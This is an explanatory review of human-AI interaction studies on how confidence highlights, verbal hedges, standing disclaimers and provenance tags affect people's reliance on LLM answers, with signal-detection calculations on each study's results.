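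Each programmer worked once without highlights, once with highlights on tokens with a low generation probability, and once with highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to edit. A token is a unit of text that a model writes, such as a word, part of a word or a symbol. The order of the programs and their pairing with the three conditions were random.

To find out which tokens programmers were likely to edit, the researchers had nine other people correct the Codex programs beforehand, six to each program. They highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. They set the cut-off for generation probability at 69.4% so that both methods marked about the same amount of code (205 characters for generation probability and 203 for likely edits). Any difference in the results therefore came from where the highlights were rather than how much they covered.

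The two methods highlighted very different parts of the code. One program was supposed to convert numbers to base 7 but added an unwanted "0" to every result. The edit-based method highlighted only that "0", while the method based on generation probability highlighted correct words such as "if", "else" and "return".

| | No highlights | Low generation probability | Likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
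| Average time (minutes, limit of 10) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Programmers who ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added to the code | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers finished significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with those based on generation probability. Compared with no highlights, the edit-based ones significantly reduced the amount of code programmers had to add, but the reduction in time was not quite significant (p = 0.066). The differences in unit tests passed could be due to chance. Highlighting low generation probability did not significantly improve any of these measures.

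The generation-probability highlights went wrong because generation probability barely distinguished faulty code from sound code. Programmers working without highlights changed 21% of all the tokens in the code. They changed 23% of the tokens that the generation-probability method would have marked, compared with 47% of those that the edit-based method would have marked.

The programmers also responded differently to the two kinds of highlight. When the tokens were highlighted, the share that programmers changed rose from 23% to 26% for generation probability and from 47% to 65% for likely edits. They were selective about which highlights they acted on, and one said of those based on generation probability that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

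This comparison favoured the edit-based method, because its highlights came from people who had already corrected the same three programs. Vasconcelos and colleagues call it a best case. So in both experiments where highlighting worked, one in search and one in code, the researchers had made sure that the colours closely matched the errors. When Vasconcelos and colleagues based the highlights on the model's raw generation probabilities, they did not work.

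### Which signal a colour should follow

Generation probability is how likely the model was to produce a particular wording rather than any other. It can differ from the probability that the statement is correct. In the invented examples below, a tool turns text red when the text's generation probability is 50% or less.

| What the model writes | Generation probability | What it might have written instead | Colour | Does the reader need to check? |
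|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo space of "47" cubic feet | 40% | Other figures, such as 81 or 90 | Red | Yes, the other figures contradict it |
| A "roomy" car | 35% | "Spacious" or "large" | Red | No, the other words mean much the same |
| Cargo space of "47" cubic feet, which is the seats-up figure | 95% | Other figures, all unlikely | Green | Yes, the figure is wrong |

The first row resembles the search experiment. Two different cargo figures are usually two different claims, so a low probability is a sign that the model has no firm answer. The second row resembles much of what happened with code. There are many good names for a new variable, so the model gives each a low probability even though none is a mistake. This probably explains why a similar signal could be useful for measurements and nearly useless for code. The third row describes a danger in both settings, because a model can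 be consistently wrong.

The colour should therefore depend on how likely the reader is to need to change the marked item. The model's confidence in its wording is a reasonable substitute only when different wordings would mean different things and the model is seldom both wrong and sure. *HiLDe* (2025), a tool for writing code, tries to avoid the problem in the second row by combining the model's uncertainty about a token with the model's own prediction of whether the alternative would make a meaningful difference. This does not help with errors the model is sure about.

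Predicting edits has weaknesses too. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that a system trained on programmers' edits will learn some matters of taste, such as variable names, and will miss errors that programmers tend to overlook. A highlight also can't mark missing code. Deleting the highlighted "0" in the base 7 program made it pass all the unit tests, but it still failed in one special case that the code didn't cover. Three of the nine programmers with edit-based highlights submitted it in that state, as did three of the 10 with highlights based on generation probability and two of the 11 with none, so the highlights may not have caused the mistake. Those with edit-based highlights did make it sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 minutes for those with probability-based highlights and 7.5 for those with none. Several programmers also said they assumed unmarked code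 was correct.

A practical tool would have to predict edits in code that nobody has corrected yet. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, measured how well this can be done. They had GPT-4o attempt 1,775 programming problems, and its code passed the tests on 46% of them. When the code failed, they had stronger models look for the smallest change that would make it pass, and they used a known solution for some of the problems where this search failed. They treated the lines that had to change as the errors to predict. This method doesn't rely on what programmers notice, but it does depend on how thorough the tests are.

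Their best results came from training a small model to estimate, for each line, the probability that the repair would change it. They scored the estimates with the Brier skill score:

BSS = 1 − B / [p(1 − p)]

Here p is the share of lines that needed changing, and B is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and what happened (1 if the line changed, 0 if it didn't). A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 means the estimates were no better than giving every line the same probability, p.

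The small model scored about 0.2. If 20% of lines needed changing, for example, giving every line a probability of 20% would produce an average squared error of 0.16, and a score of 0.2 would mean an error of about 0.13. The model's estimates give some information about where the errors are, but far less than the highlights that Vasconcelos and colleagues took from people who had already corrected the code. Gros and Devanbu did not test whether programmers work better with highlights of this quality. They found some signs that a predictor trained only on code can pick out errors in ordinary prose if its probabilities are rescaled for the new material.

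## Hedges inside an answer and general warnings beneath it

LLMs can hedge within an answer using phrases such as "I'm not sure", which readers already understand, whereas they have to learn what red highlighting means. Many chatbots also show a general warning under every answer, such as "AI can make mistakes". The tenant with the lease might read "I'm not sure, but it seems you can move out on 30 June", followed by an unhedged statement about the notice period. The hedge marks only the first statement as uncertain, while the general warning applies equally to both statements and to everything else the chatbot writes.

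### Hedges placed at random

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large experiments on hedges in LLM answers. The 404 participants were given eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people could not answer from memory, and could use any source they liked. One group worked without AI. The others also saw answers from a fictional "AI system A", which were lightly edited responses collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

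One of the groups with AI saw answers without hedges. In the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or impersonal ("It's unclear, but it seems like"). The researchers chose the hedged answers at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

| | No AI | Plain answers | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges |
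|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 74% | 64% | 68% | 73% |
| Agreed with the AI overall | 58% | 81% | 78% | 75% |
| Agreed with its right answers | 78% | 89% | 89% | 90% |
| Agreed with its wrong answers | 35% | 67% | 60% | 52% |
| d′ | 1.15 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.24 |

The group without AI never saw the system's answers, so its agreement is a baseline for how often people reach the same answer unaided. The d′ values are calculated from the two rows above them. First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and significantly increased accuracy compared with plain answers. Impersonal hedges had smaller, non-significant effects. In an exploratory analysis, first-person hedges reduced overreliance from 67% to 52% without increasing underreliance. People who saw these hedges still accepted far more wrong answers than people without AI would have given.

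Random hedges cannot show which answers are wrong, so something else must explain the rise in d′. Kim and colleagues found some signs that participants checked hedged answers more. In the first-person group, participants drew on their own internet searches in 34% of responses to hedged answers and 23% of responses to unhedged ones. In comments, 11 people said the hedges had prompted them to use the links in the answer, and 13 said they had run their own search.

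But people in this group did about equally well on hedged and unhedged answers (76% and 74% correct, with a d′ of about 1.3 for both). They agreed somewhat less with hedged answers, whether right or wrong. They outperformed the group with plain answers by nearly as much on unhedged answers as on hedged ones. Seeing a few hedges may have made them more careful with every answer, as a general warning would, rather than helping them judge particular answers, as a confidence tag should. The groups may also have differed by chance, since they did not differ significantly in how often they reported searching.

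The evidence that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones is also weak. When Kim and colleagues compared the two directly, the only significant difference was that people were less willing to use the system that hedged in the first person. Impersonal hedges had the larger effect on individual answers, reducing agreement from 85% to 71%, while first-person hedges reduced it from 80% to 73%.

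People interpreted the two forms differently. When asked why the system had hedged, 21% of the first-person group cited the system's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. A reader who thinks the question is unsettled may see less point in looking for a better answer. A few participants thought the system was hedging to avoid liability or to seem more human.

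Poorly placed hedges are more harmful when the system is usually right. People accepted 95% of right answers without an impersonal hedge and 83% of those with one. If they behaved the same way with a system that was right 95% of the time, they would correctly accept or reject about 92% of unhedged answers but only 81% of hedged ones.

### Wording matched to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues studied what people conclude from an LLM's wording, and whether they judge its answers more accurately when the wording matches the model's confidence. They asked 301 people to estimate the probability that an LLM's answer was right. Each person saw 40 questions with the answers and, in most cases, explanations. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from its generation probabilities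 and did not show it to participants.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discrimination (AUC, higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People reading default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| People reading matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
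| People reading default explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| People reading matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

With default explanations, people generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. The choice of questions may explain some of this. The researchers picked questions from across the range of model confidence, and GPT-4o got 63% of them right, compared with 85% of the larger set they were drawn from. People used to a more reliable system would expect too much. But the choice of questions does not explain why people's judgments separated right answers from wrong ones so much less well than the model's own confidence did on the same questions.

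When Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations, people were more confident in longer responses but no better at judging them. The median GPT-3.5 response had 115 words in the long version, 34 in the short one and nine when it gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. Across the three models, people's AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for responses with no explanation.

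The gain from matched wording comes from a simulation. Participants saw "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" wording regardless of how confident the model was, and the researchers later kept only the responses where the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched a confidence of up to 65%, "somewhat sure" matched 65% to 75%, and "sure" matched anything higher. The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which exaggerates the benefit. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, people's AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65, still better than the 0.59 for default explanations.

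Changing the wording could also change the argument. One question was about what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. When the researchers told it to explain briefly why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might have different velocities and then gave a different answer. A reader could doubt such a response because of the bad physics rather than the hedge. In another experiment, with 81 people, the models instead rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, and people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improved by a similar amount.

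As with numerical scores, better judgement of the answers did not lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and matched wording did not make these more accurate. Participants chose the LLM's answer in 82% of all multiple-choice responses. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM was right on 39% of the same questions.

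### Whether models hedge when they are unsure

Steyvers and colleagues produced the hedges by prompting the models, but ordinary users rely on the hedges a model writes by itself, which may not match its confidence. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, measured this with factual questions. They asked people to rate how confident various hedged sentences sounded, from 0 to 100, and trained a small model to predict those ratings. They then used this model to score the wording of LLM answers and calculated how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

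The table gives the AUC for four models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The last column shows the results when the researchers asked for a numerical confidence score instead.

| | Plain question | Told to hedge when unsure | Asked for a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

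GPT-5's ordinary wording did not separate right answers from wrong ones at all, and instructing it to hedge barely helped. Its numerical confidence scores were much better, so it did have useful information about its own reliability. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4's hedges became informative after a simple instruction, but its numerical scores were useless. Tao and colleagues counted "I don't know" as zero confidence, so a high AUC may partly reflect a model's tendency to decline questions.

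Training can improve default hedges. Tao and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempt the same question several times and measured how consistent its answers were. They then trained it on sentences whose hedging matched that consistency. Its AUC rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on one set of questions, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may hedge better or worse.

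A model could also use hedges consistently but with its own meanings, so that "perhaps" always went with high confidence. Users might learn such a code in time. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had each model answer the same question repeatedly and defined its confidence in a sentence as

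confidence = 1 − (number of repeated answers that contradict the sentence / number of repeated answers)

They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing a given hedge. For GPT-5, a hedge's average on one set of questions predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with that hedge to within about 11 percentage points when the questions came from the same set. On other sets, the typical error was 26 points. Someone who learned how confident GPT-5 is when it uses "likely" in one subject could badly misjudge its confidence in another.

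Different hedges also tended to go with similar levels of confidence. For most models, the ranking of hedges by confidence looked similar across tasks largely because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a category. When they left it out, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For these models, whether a sentence has a hedge at all is more informative than which hedge it has. The method measures consistency rather than truth, so a mistake that a model repeats every time counts as high confidence.

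Even if a model used hedging words with perfect consistency, readers would interpret them differently. Tao and colleagues point out that one person could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% confidence and another 70%.

### Why a constant warning cannot separate right from wrong

A standing warning avoids these problems because it does not try to follow the model's confidence. For the same reason, it cannot show which answers are wrong. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is right, once the reader has seen a warning, are

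(odds before the warning) × P(warning given a right answer) / P(warning given a wrong answer)

If the warning appears under every answer, both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay the same. The reader may still learn that the system is less reliable than they had thought, but that lowers their opinion of every answer alike. In the terms of signal detection, their threshold for acceptance rises by some amount k, which cancels out of d′:

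[z(H) − k] − [z(F) − k] = z(H) − z(F)

The earlier readers without labels accepted 70% of 80 right answers and 50% of 20 wrong ones. If a warning raised their threshold for accepting an answer by half a standard deviation, they would accept about 51% of the right answers and 31% of the wrong ones. They would accept four fewer wrong answers but reject 15 more right ones, so their correct decisions would fall from 66 to about 55.

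Defenders of standing warnings can reply that the warnings are meant to make people check. Checking brings in new information, so the argument above no longer applies, and a standing warning could help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the warning led the same readers to check 34 of the 100 answers at random, and that checking always revealed the truth. They would then accept about 64 right answers and seven wrong ones, and d′ would rise from 0.52 to about 1.3.

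A warning tied to particular answers helps readers find more errors with the same amount of checking. In the earlier example, the 34 answers with an amber flag included 14 of the 20 wrong ones, while a random 34 would include about seven. Readers who checked only the flagged answers and treated the rest as before would accept three wrong answers instead of seven.

People who see only a standing warning can still choose sensibly what to check. It is worth checking an answer when

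p × L > cost of checking

where p is the probability that the answer is wrong and L is the harm that checking would prevent. A standing warning suggests the same p for every answer, so the reader can choose only by the stakes, for instance by checking a drug dose but not a film title. A good hedge also shows where p is higher.

### What disclaimers did in an experiment

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson compared a constant disclaimer with two other ways of reducing overreliance. About 400 people answered two LSAT logical reasoning questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered first on their own, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The LSAT advice was equally likely to be right or wrong.

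One group saw the advice unchanged. The second saw it with a fixed reminder to verify the information because the model might not know the full context. The third saw words with a low generation probability highlighted in red or pink. The fourth saw an "implicit answer", which gave the reasoning but left people to work out the recommendation. The table shows how the last three groups differed from the first.

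| | Overreliance on the LSAT | Underreliance on the LSAT | Estimating the jars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Lower | Lower | Less weight on the advice, with no better reliance overall |
| Highlighting | Significantly lower | Higher, but not significantly | Significantly less willing to adopt helpful advice in full |
| Implicit answer | Significantly lower | Higher, but not significantly | Significantly less overreliance, but more underreliance when any move towards the advice counts as reliance |

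The disclaimer, the simplest of the three designs, was the only one to significantly improve the study's combined measure of appropriate reliance, and it did so only on the LSAT. None of the three significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers on either task. Across all groups, LSAT accuracy rose from 36% before the advice to 46% afterwards. It would have reached 62% if people had always picked the right answer when either they or the AI had it.

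The combined measure is the share of helpful advice that people followed divided by the share of unhelpful advice they followed. This ratio can rise merely because people become warier. Someone who follows 60% of helpful advice and 40% of unhelpful advice has a ratio of 1.5 and a d′ of about 0.5. With a stricter threshold and the same d′, they might follow 40% of the helpful advice and 22% of the unhelpful advice, which would raise the ratio to about 1.8. Wariness alone doesn't explain the disclaimer result, because underreliance also fell. But the result comes from two questions and roughly 170 usable answers per group, and it is one positive result among many comparisons.

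The difference between the tasks fits the idea that warnings prompt people to check. After reading the disclaimer, people could go back to the LSAT question and test the argument against the text. They could not check an estimate of the beans in a jar this way, and there the disclaimer only made them give the advice less weight. The experiment did not test this explanation directly. Bo and colleagues mention earlier classroom research in which a disclaimer reduced students' overreliance on wrong guidance from an LLM.

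### Whether people stop noticing the warning

In this experiment, only one of the four groups saw the disclaimer, and each person in that group saw it just four times. Bo and colleagues warn that the effect may not last, because people learn to ignore warnings that usually turn out to be unfounded. They expect disclaimers to work best for new users or for tools people use only occasionally.

A standing warning is like an alarm that sounds for every answer. Its positive predictive value is the system's error rate, perhaps 5%, so it falls as the system improves. People ignored many alarms that were right far more often. Checking an answer may be less of a burden than shutting down a machine, but someone who checks 20 answers and finds one mistake has a reason to stop checking.

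Direct evidence of habituation would come from tracking people's eyes or measuring how often they check answers over weeks of use. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) offers much weaker evidence, from 52 people who rated short texts about finance, medicine and AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, and others had one in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted each text and how much the disclaimer had influenced them.

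The position of the disclaimer made no significant difference to its reported influence. Todkar suggests that people overlook banners on AI content, as they overlook advertisements on web pages. This rests on nearly equal average influence ratings for the banner (3.11) and for no disclaimer (3.12). But people reported a moderate influence from a disclaimer even when there was none, which casts doubt on the whole measure. A single session of about ten texts also could not show habituation over time.

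One survey participant said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and so increased their confidence in the information. If some people read a warning as a sign of honesty, they may be more willing to accept wrong answers, though one comment cannot show how common this is. The tone of the surrounding text may also counteract a disclaimer. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) cites a user study by Metzger, Miller and colleagues (2024) that set limitation disclaimers against an authoritative style. In Todkar's survey, persuasive phrases such as "experts recommend" made almost no difference to the reported influence of disclaimers (3.26 with them, 3.23 without), but the same doubts about the measure apply.

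Bo and colleagues suggest varying where disclaimers appear in a conversation, or showing them only when errors are especially likely. Varying the position might hold people's attention longer, but it would not show which answers to doubt. Showing the warning only when errors are likely would make it a confidence tag, which would require a signal that separates the system's right answers from its wrong ones.

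## Tags that link an answer to facts in the question

Confidence tags and warnings give readers a reason to doubt an answer, while provenance labels, which show where a statement came from, give them something to check. The easiest source to check is the user's own question, because the reader already has it. If the tenant pastes her lease into a chatbot, a label could connect "two months' notice" in the answer to the same words in clause 8. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2026) tested such links in *HoT*, using arithmetic and reading problems. People judged answers faster when they could see the links, but also accepted many more wrong answers.

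### How the tags work

A chain of thought is the step-by-step working that an LLM writes before its final answer. Highlighted Chain of Thought (HoT) is a way of prompting a model to mark which parts of that working come from the question. The model first repeats the question, with numbered tags around the key facts. It then writes its answer and puts a tag with the same number around any phrase that refers to the same fact. The interface shows each number as a colour, so a figure in the answer has the same background colour as its source in the question.

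One of the worked examples in the prompt is about a family that recycles 144 cans and receives $0.50 for every 12.

| Tag | Phrase in the question | Matching phrase in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "every 12 cans" | "12", where the answer divides 144 by 12 |
| 2 | "$0.50" | "$0.50", where the answer multiplies it by 12 sets of cans |
| 5 | "144 cans" | "144" |
| None | – | The results: 12 sets of cans and $6 |

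The last row follows from the method's rule that the model should leave a calculated result untagged, because the result is new information with no match in the question. The colours therefore mark the facts the model started from, but not how it used them.

A fact counts as key if nobody could answer the question without it. Nguyen and colleagues tagged 15 examples by hand, then had GPT-4o use them to produce eight examples for each set of problems. Their published code colours the first fact red and the second green. These colours have no meaning, unlike in the search tool, where red was a sign of doubt.

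Across five models and 22 tasks, this prompting raised the models' own accuracy by two to three percentage points on average for most kinds of task, and by about 11 points on puzzles and maths problems with unusual conditions. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that having to tag the facts they are given helps models make better use of them.

### The test on students

The human test used 120 tagged answers to arithmetic word problems and questions about short passages. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers made an untagged version of each answer by removing only the tags, so any difference in people's judgements should come from the coloured tags. They randomly assigned 63 students to see only tagged or only untagged answers. Each student judged whether ten answers were correct, with up to two minutes for each and no scratch paper or outside help.

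The first three rows below are the reported averages. The last three are calculations from them.

| | Without tags | With tags |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62.38 seconds | 47.26 seconds |
| Accuracy on right answers | 78.82% | 84.48% |
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 72.21% | 54.83% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 27.79% | 45.17% |
| d′ | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| c | −0.11 | −0.45 |

The two values of d′ come from the acceptance rates:

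without tags: z(78.82%) − z(27.79%) = 0.80 + 0.59 = 1.39

with tags: z(84.48%) − z(45.17%) = 1.01 + 0.12 ≈ 1.14

The tags did not help the students tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Like the green tick in the earlier example, they made people more willing to accept any answer, as the lower value of c shows. On the mix of answers the students judged, accuracy was about 70% with tags and 76% without.

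Nguyen and colleagues give the spread around each average but report no significance test. If those figures are standard deviations between students, and the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% margin of error is roughly 13 points for the 17-point loss on wrong answers and about 12 points for the 6-point gain on right answers. By this rough calculation, the loss is probably real, but the gain could easily be due to chance. The fall in d′ could also be due to chance, so the best-supported finding is that students shifted towards accepting answers.

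The scoring of slow answers complicates the comparison. When a student took more than two minutes, the researchers recorded a judgement of "incorrect", reasoning that someone who can't verify an answer in time has little confidence in it. Running out of time therefore counted as a correct judgement if the answer was wrong and as a mistake if it was right. Students without tags took longer, so they probably ran out of time more often, which would push the results in the direction the table shows.

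The rule could explain the gain on right answers but is unlikely to explain the harm on wrong ones. Assuming nobody with tags ran out of time, leaving out the other group's time-outs would remove the difference on right answers if about 7% of that group's judgements of them had timed out. For wrong answers, nearly 40% would have to have timed out.

### A sound premise and a sound conclusion

An argument establishes its conclusion only if its premises are true and the conclusion follows from them. A correct tag shows that a premise in the answer matches a statement in the question, but not whether the next step follows. Four wrong answers that students accepted show this difference.

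| Problem | What the answer did | Given answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog covers 5 miles of a city every 241 minutes. How long does it take to cover 85 miles? | Found that 85 miles is 17 times 5 miles, then multiplied 17 by 241 wrongly | 4,100 | 4,097 |
| A man has ¥90 towards a ¥420 festival, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. How much is he missing? | Worked out the club's ¥84 but never subtracted it | 330 | 246 |
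| In how many regions did an uprising start? | Counted the three where it started and three more to which it spread | 6 | 3 |
| How many field goals did a kicker score in the fourth quarter? | Missed the last one, which the model had not tagged | 2 | 3 |

In the fog problem, the tags draw attention to 241, 5 and 85, which a reader can trace back to the question and find correct. The mistake is in the multiplication. Someone who looked at the last digits would see, without scratch paper, that 17 × 241 must end in 7.

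The field-goal answer fails differently, because it leaves out a premise. Its links can all be accurate even though it ignores the fact that matters, as an answer about the tenant's lease could ignore clause 3.

Even when the premises are correct, the conclusion is less likely to be right as the number of reasoning steps grows. If each step has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, five steps will lead to a right conclusion only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

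The tags link the answer to the model's rewritten copy of the question, so the tagged fact may itself be wrong. In one case, the passage mentioned 802 men and 231 women and children, and a Llama model copied the second number as 201. (The passage gives a total of 1,003, which fits 201 but not 231.) The model then subtracted 201 from 802 and got 601 instead of 571. A tag on the 201 in the answer would link it to the same error in the rewritten question, and a reader would notice only by checking the original passage.

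The reason the colours made students more accepting is less certain. Someone who matches several coloured facts to the question may feel that they have checked the answer, when they have checked only its inputs. People without tags have to search the question for each figure, and may notice an unused fact as they do. Readers may also take the colours as a general sign of care, much as people trust answers more when they have citations, even random ones. The test recorded only decisions and times, so it can't show which of these explanations are right.

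The time saved is also ambiguous, because students may have found the relevant facts sooner or stopped checking sooner. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) tested a related system that links generated text to the data behind it. With the links, people judged each example in 1.98 minutes instead of 2.50, felt slightly more confident (4.63 out of 5, against 4.44) and found the task easier. These results are good if people also caught the errors, but people who checked less would also be faster and could feel more confident.

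### When most answers are right

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the tags made people accept wrong answers. Their reply is that LLMs are usually right, so a gain on right answers counts for more than a loss on wrong ones. They estimate people's overall accuracy as

P = m × (accuracy on right answers) + (1 − m) × (accuracy on wrong answers)

where m is the share of the model's answers that are right. Applying this to 17 sets of problems, they estimate that people would be 3.33 percentage points more accurate with tags on average.

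The arithmetic is correct, but it depends heavily on m. Tags add 5.66 points on right answers and subtract 17.38 on wrong ones, so the two effects cancel when

5.66 × m = 17.38 × (1 − m)

which gives m ≈ 75%. Below that, tags lower overall accuracy. The researchers' own estimates include such a case, a set of questions about the positions of shapes. With HoT, the five models were right on 59% to 72% of them, and the estimate for people was lower with tags for every model.

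The next table applies the formula to models of different accuracy. All its figures are calculations from the students' average results.

| Model's answers that are right | People's accuracy without tags | People's accuracy with tags | Accuracy if people accepted everything | Wrong answers accepted per 1,000, without tags | Wrong answers accepted per 1,000, with tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.5% | 69.7% | 50% | 139 | 226 |
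| 75% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 75% | 69 | 113 |
| 90% | 78.2% | 81.5% | 90% | 28 | 45 |
| 95% | 78.5% | 83.0% | 95% | 14 | 23 |

At 90%, people with tags would make more correct decisions overall. In every 1,000 answers, they would accept about 51 more right answers, but also about 17 more wrong ones (45 instead of 28). Tags would therefore be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did less than three times the harm of rejecting a right one (51 / 17 = 3). Tags would also save people about four hours per 1,000 answers, or roughly 15 minutes for each extra wrong answer they accepted.

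As the column for accepting everything shows, once a model is right more than about 78% of the time, people would score higher by accepting every answer unread than by judging the answers with tags. This is a deeper problem with the reply, because it makes overall accuracy a poor measure of whether tags help people catch errors. With tags, the share of wrong answers that people rejected fell from 72% to 55%.

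The estimated gain of 3.33 points also combines the model's higher accuracy with any help the tags give readers. For the tagged condition, Nguyen and colleagues use the model's accuracy with HoT prompting, which is usually higher than its accuracy with an ordinary chain of thought. On one set of algebra problems, a model's accuracy rose from 81% to 96%, and the estimate for people rose by 5.8 points. If the model had stayed at 81% in both conditions, the same formula would give a gain of only 1.4 points. Most of the improvement there came from the model making fewer mistakes, and a developer could keep that benefit by using the tags in the prompt and hiding them from the reader.

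The formula also assumes that people would judge every kind of answer as well as the students judged simple arithmetic and short passages. The models in these tests, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are much less capable than current ones. A newer model would make fewer mistakes on such problems, which favours the base-rate reply. But its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, and people who rarely see an error may check less carefully. The test can't measure either effect, because its students saw wrong answers half the time.

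### Rating the tags with a second model

Nguyen and colleagues propose reducing the overreliance by having another LLM rate each tag. They had Gemini 3 Flash rate its confidence in each tag as low, medium or high for 240 tagged answers, half of them wrong. The interface could then show low-rated tags in a fainter colour.

| Rating | Tags in right answers | Tags in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.0% | 13.8% |
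| Medium | 14.8% | 13.2% |
| High | 79.2% | 73.0% |

Low ratings were more than twice as common in wrong answers, so they give some information about whether an answer is right. But nearly three-quarters of the tags in wrong answers still had a high rating, and a reader would see those tags at full strength. If a model is right 90% of the time, then by Bayes' rule a low rating on one randomly chosen tag lowers the probability that the answer is right to about 80%, while a high rating raises it only to about 91%. Treating a low rating as a sign of a wrong answer gives a d′ of about 0.47 for a single tag. Several tags together could distinguish right from wrong answers better, depending on how much low ratings cluster in the same answers.

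The weakness is that the second model judges only whether each tagged phrase is important to the question and matches its partner, not whether the answer then uses those facts correctly. In the fog problem, tags on 241, 5 and 85 would deserve high ratings even though the product would be wrong. Ratings could help when a model tags irrelevant facts or pairs them badly, but they can't correct the false impression that well-matched facts make an answer correct.

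The researchers did not test the faded tags on people. Readers might look more closely at a faint tag, ignore it, or trust the bright tags around it more than before. The students' results with ordinary tags are a reason not to assume that readers would look more closely.

The second model could check the reasoning directly by judging the whole answer, but its verdict would need to be reliable. In a separate test with older models, Nguyen and colleagues found that LLM judges reading tagged text recognised only 36% to 68% of wrong answers, depending on the judge. Tags helped some judges and hindered others.

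Another approach is to mark the reasoning steps themselves. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes ReasonDiag, an interface that highlights errors in a chain of thought and uses the links between premises and conclusions to show how an error spreads. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports that people identified the exact step containing the error 85.2% of the time with iGraph, one of the interactive layouts tested, compared with 66.1% for an ordinary chain of thought. iGraph helped people find errors but did not make them significantly faster, the reverse of the result for tags on premises.

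## Answers divided into labelled reasoning points

The colouring in the last section marked the facts an answer started from but not its reasoning. A developer could instead mark the reasoning by splitting an answer into a main claim with supporting and opposing points, as in the tenant's example, and scoring each part separately. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared this layout with simpler marks on the same answers. People who saw labelled points checked less, and none of the marks significantly improved accuracy.

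### Four displays of the same answers

The 192 participants lived in the United States. Nearly all had a degree, and none worked in medicine. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether an adult who has never had chickenpox can get shingles. For each question they read an answer that GPT-4o mini had written in advance, and four of these eight answers were wrong. Before deciding, participants could open the links in the answer or run a Google search from a panel on the page.

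Forty-eight people saw the answers without any mark. The other three groups, also of 48, saw the same content with one of these marks.

| Mark | What people saw | Where the score came from |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | A red bar and a percentage showing the uncertainty of the whole answer | The model stated a number along with its answer |
| Shaded words | Red behind the words, darker where uncertainty was higher, with a cut-off that readers could adjust | The model's generation probabilities |
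| Labelled points | A diagram linking a central claim to points that supported or attacked it, each with a percentage | The model split its answer into points, labelled them and stated a number for each, and the researchers adjusted the numbers with a method from earlier work |

Models often write a word in several pieces, so the researchers had to combine the probabilities of the pieces. For a word of n pieces with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, they calculated

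uncertainty = 1 − exp[(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n]

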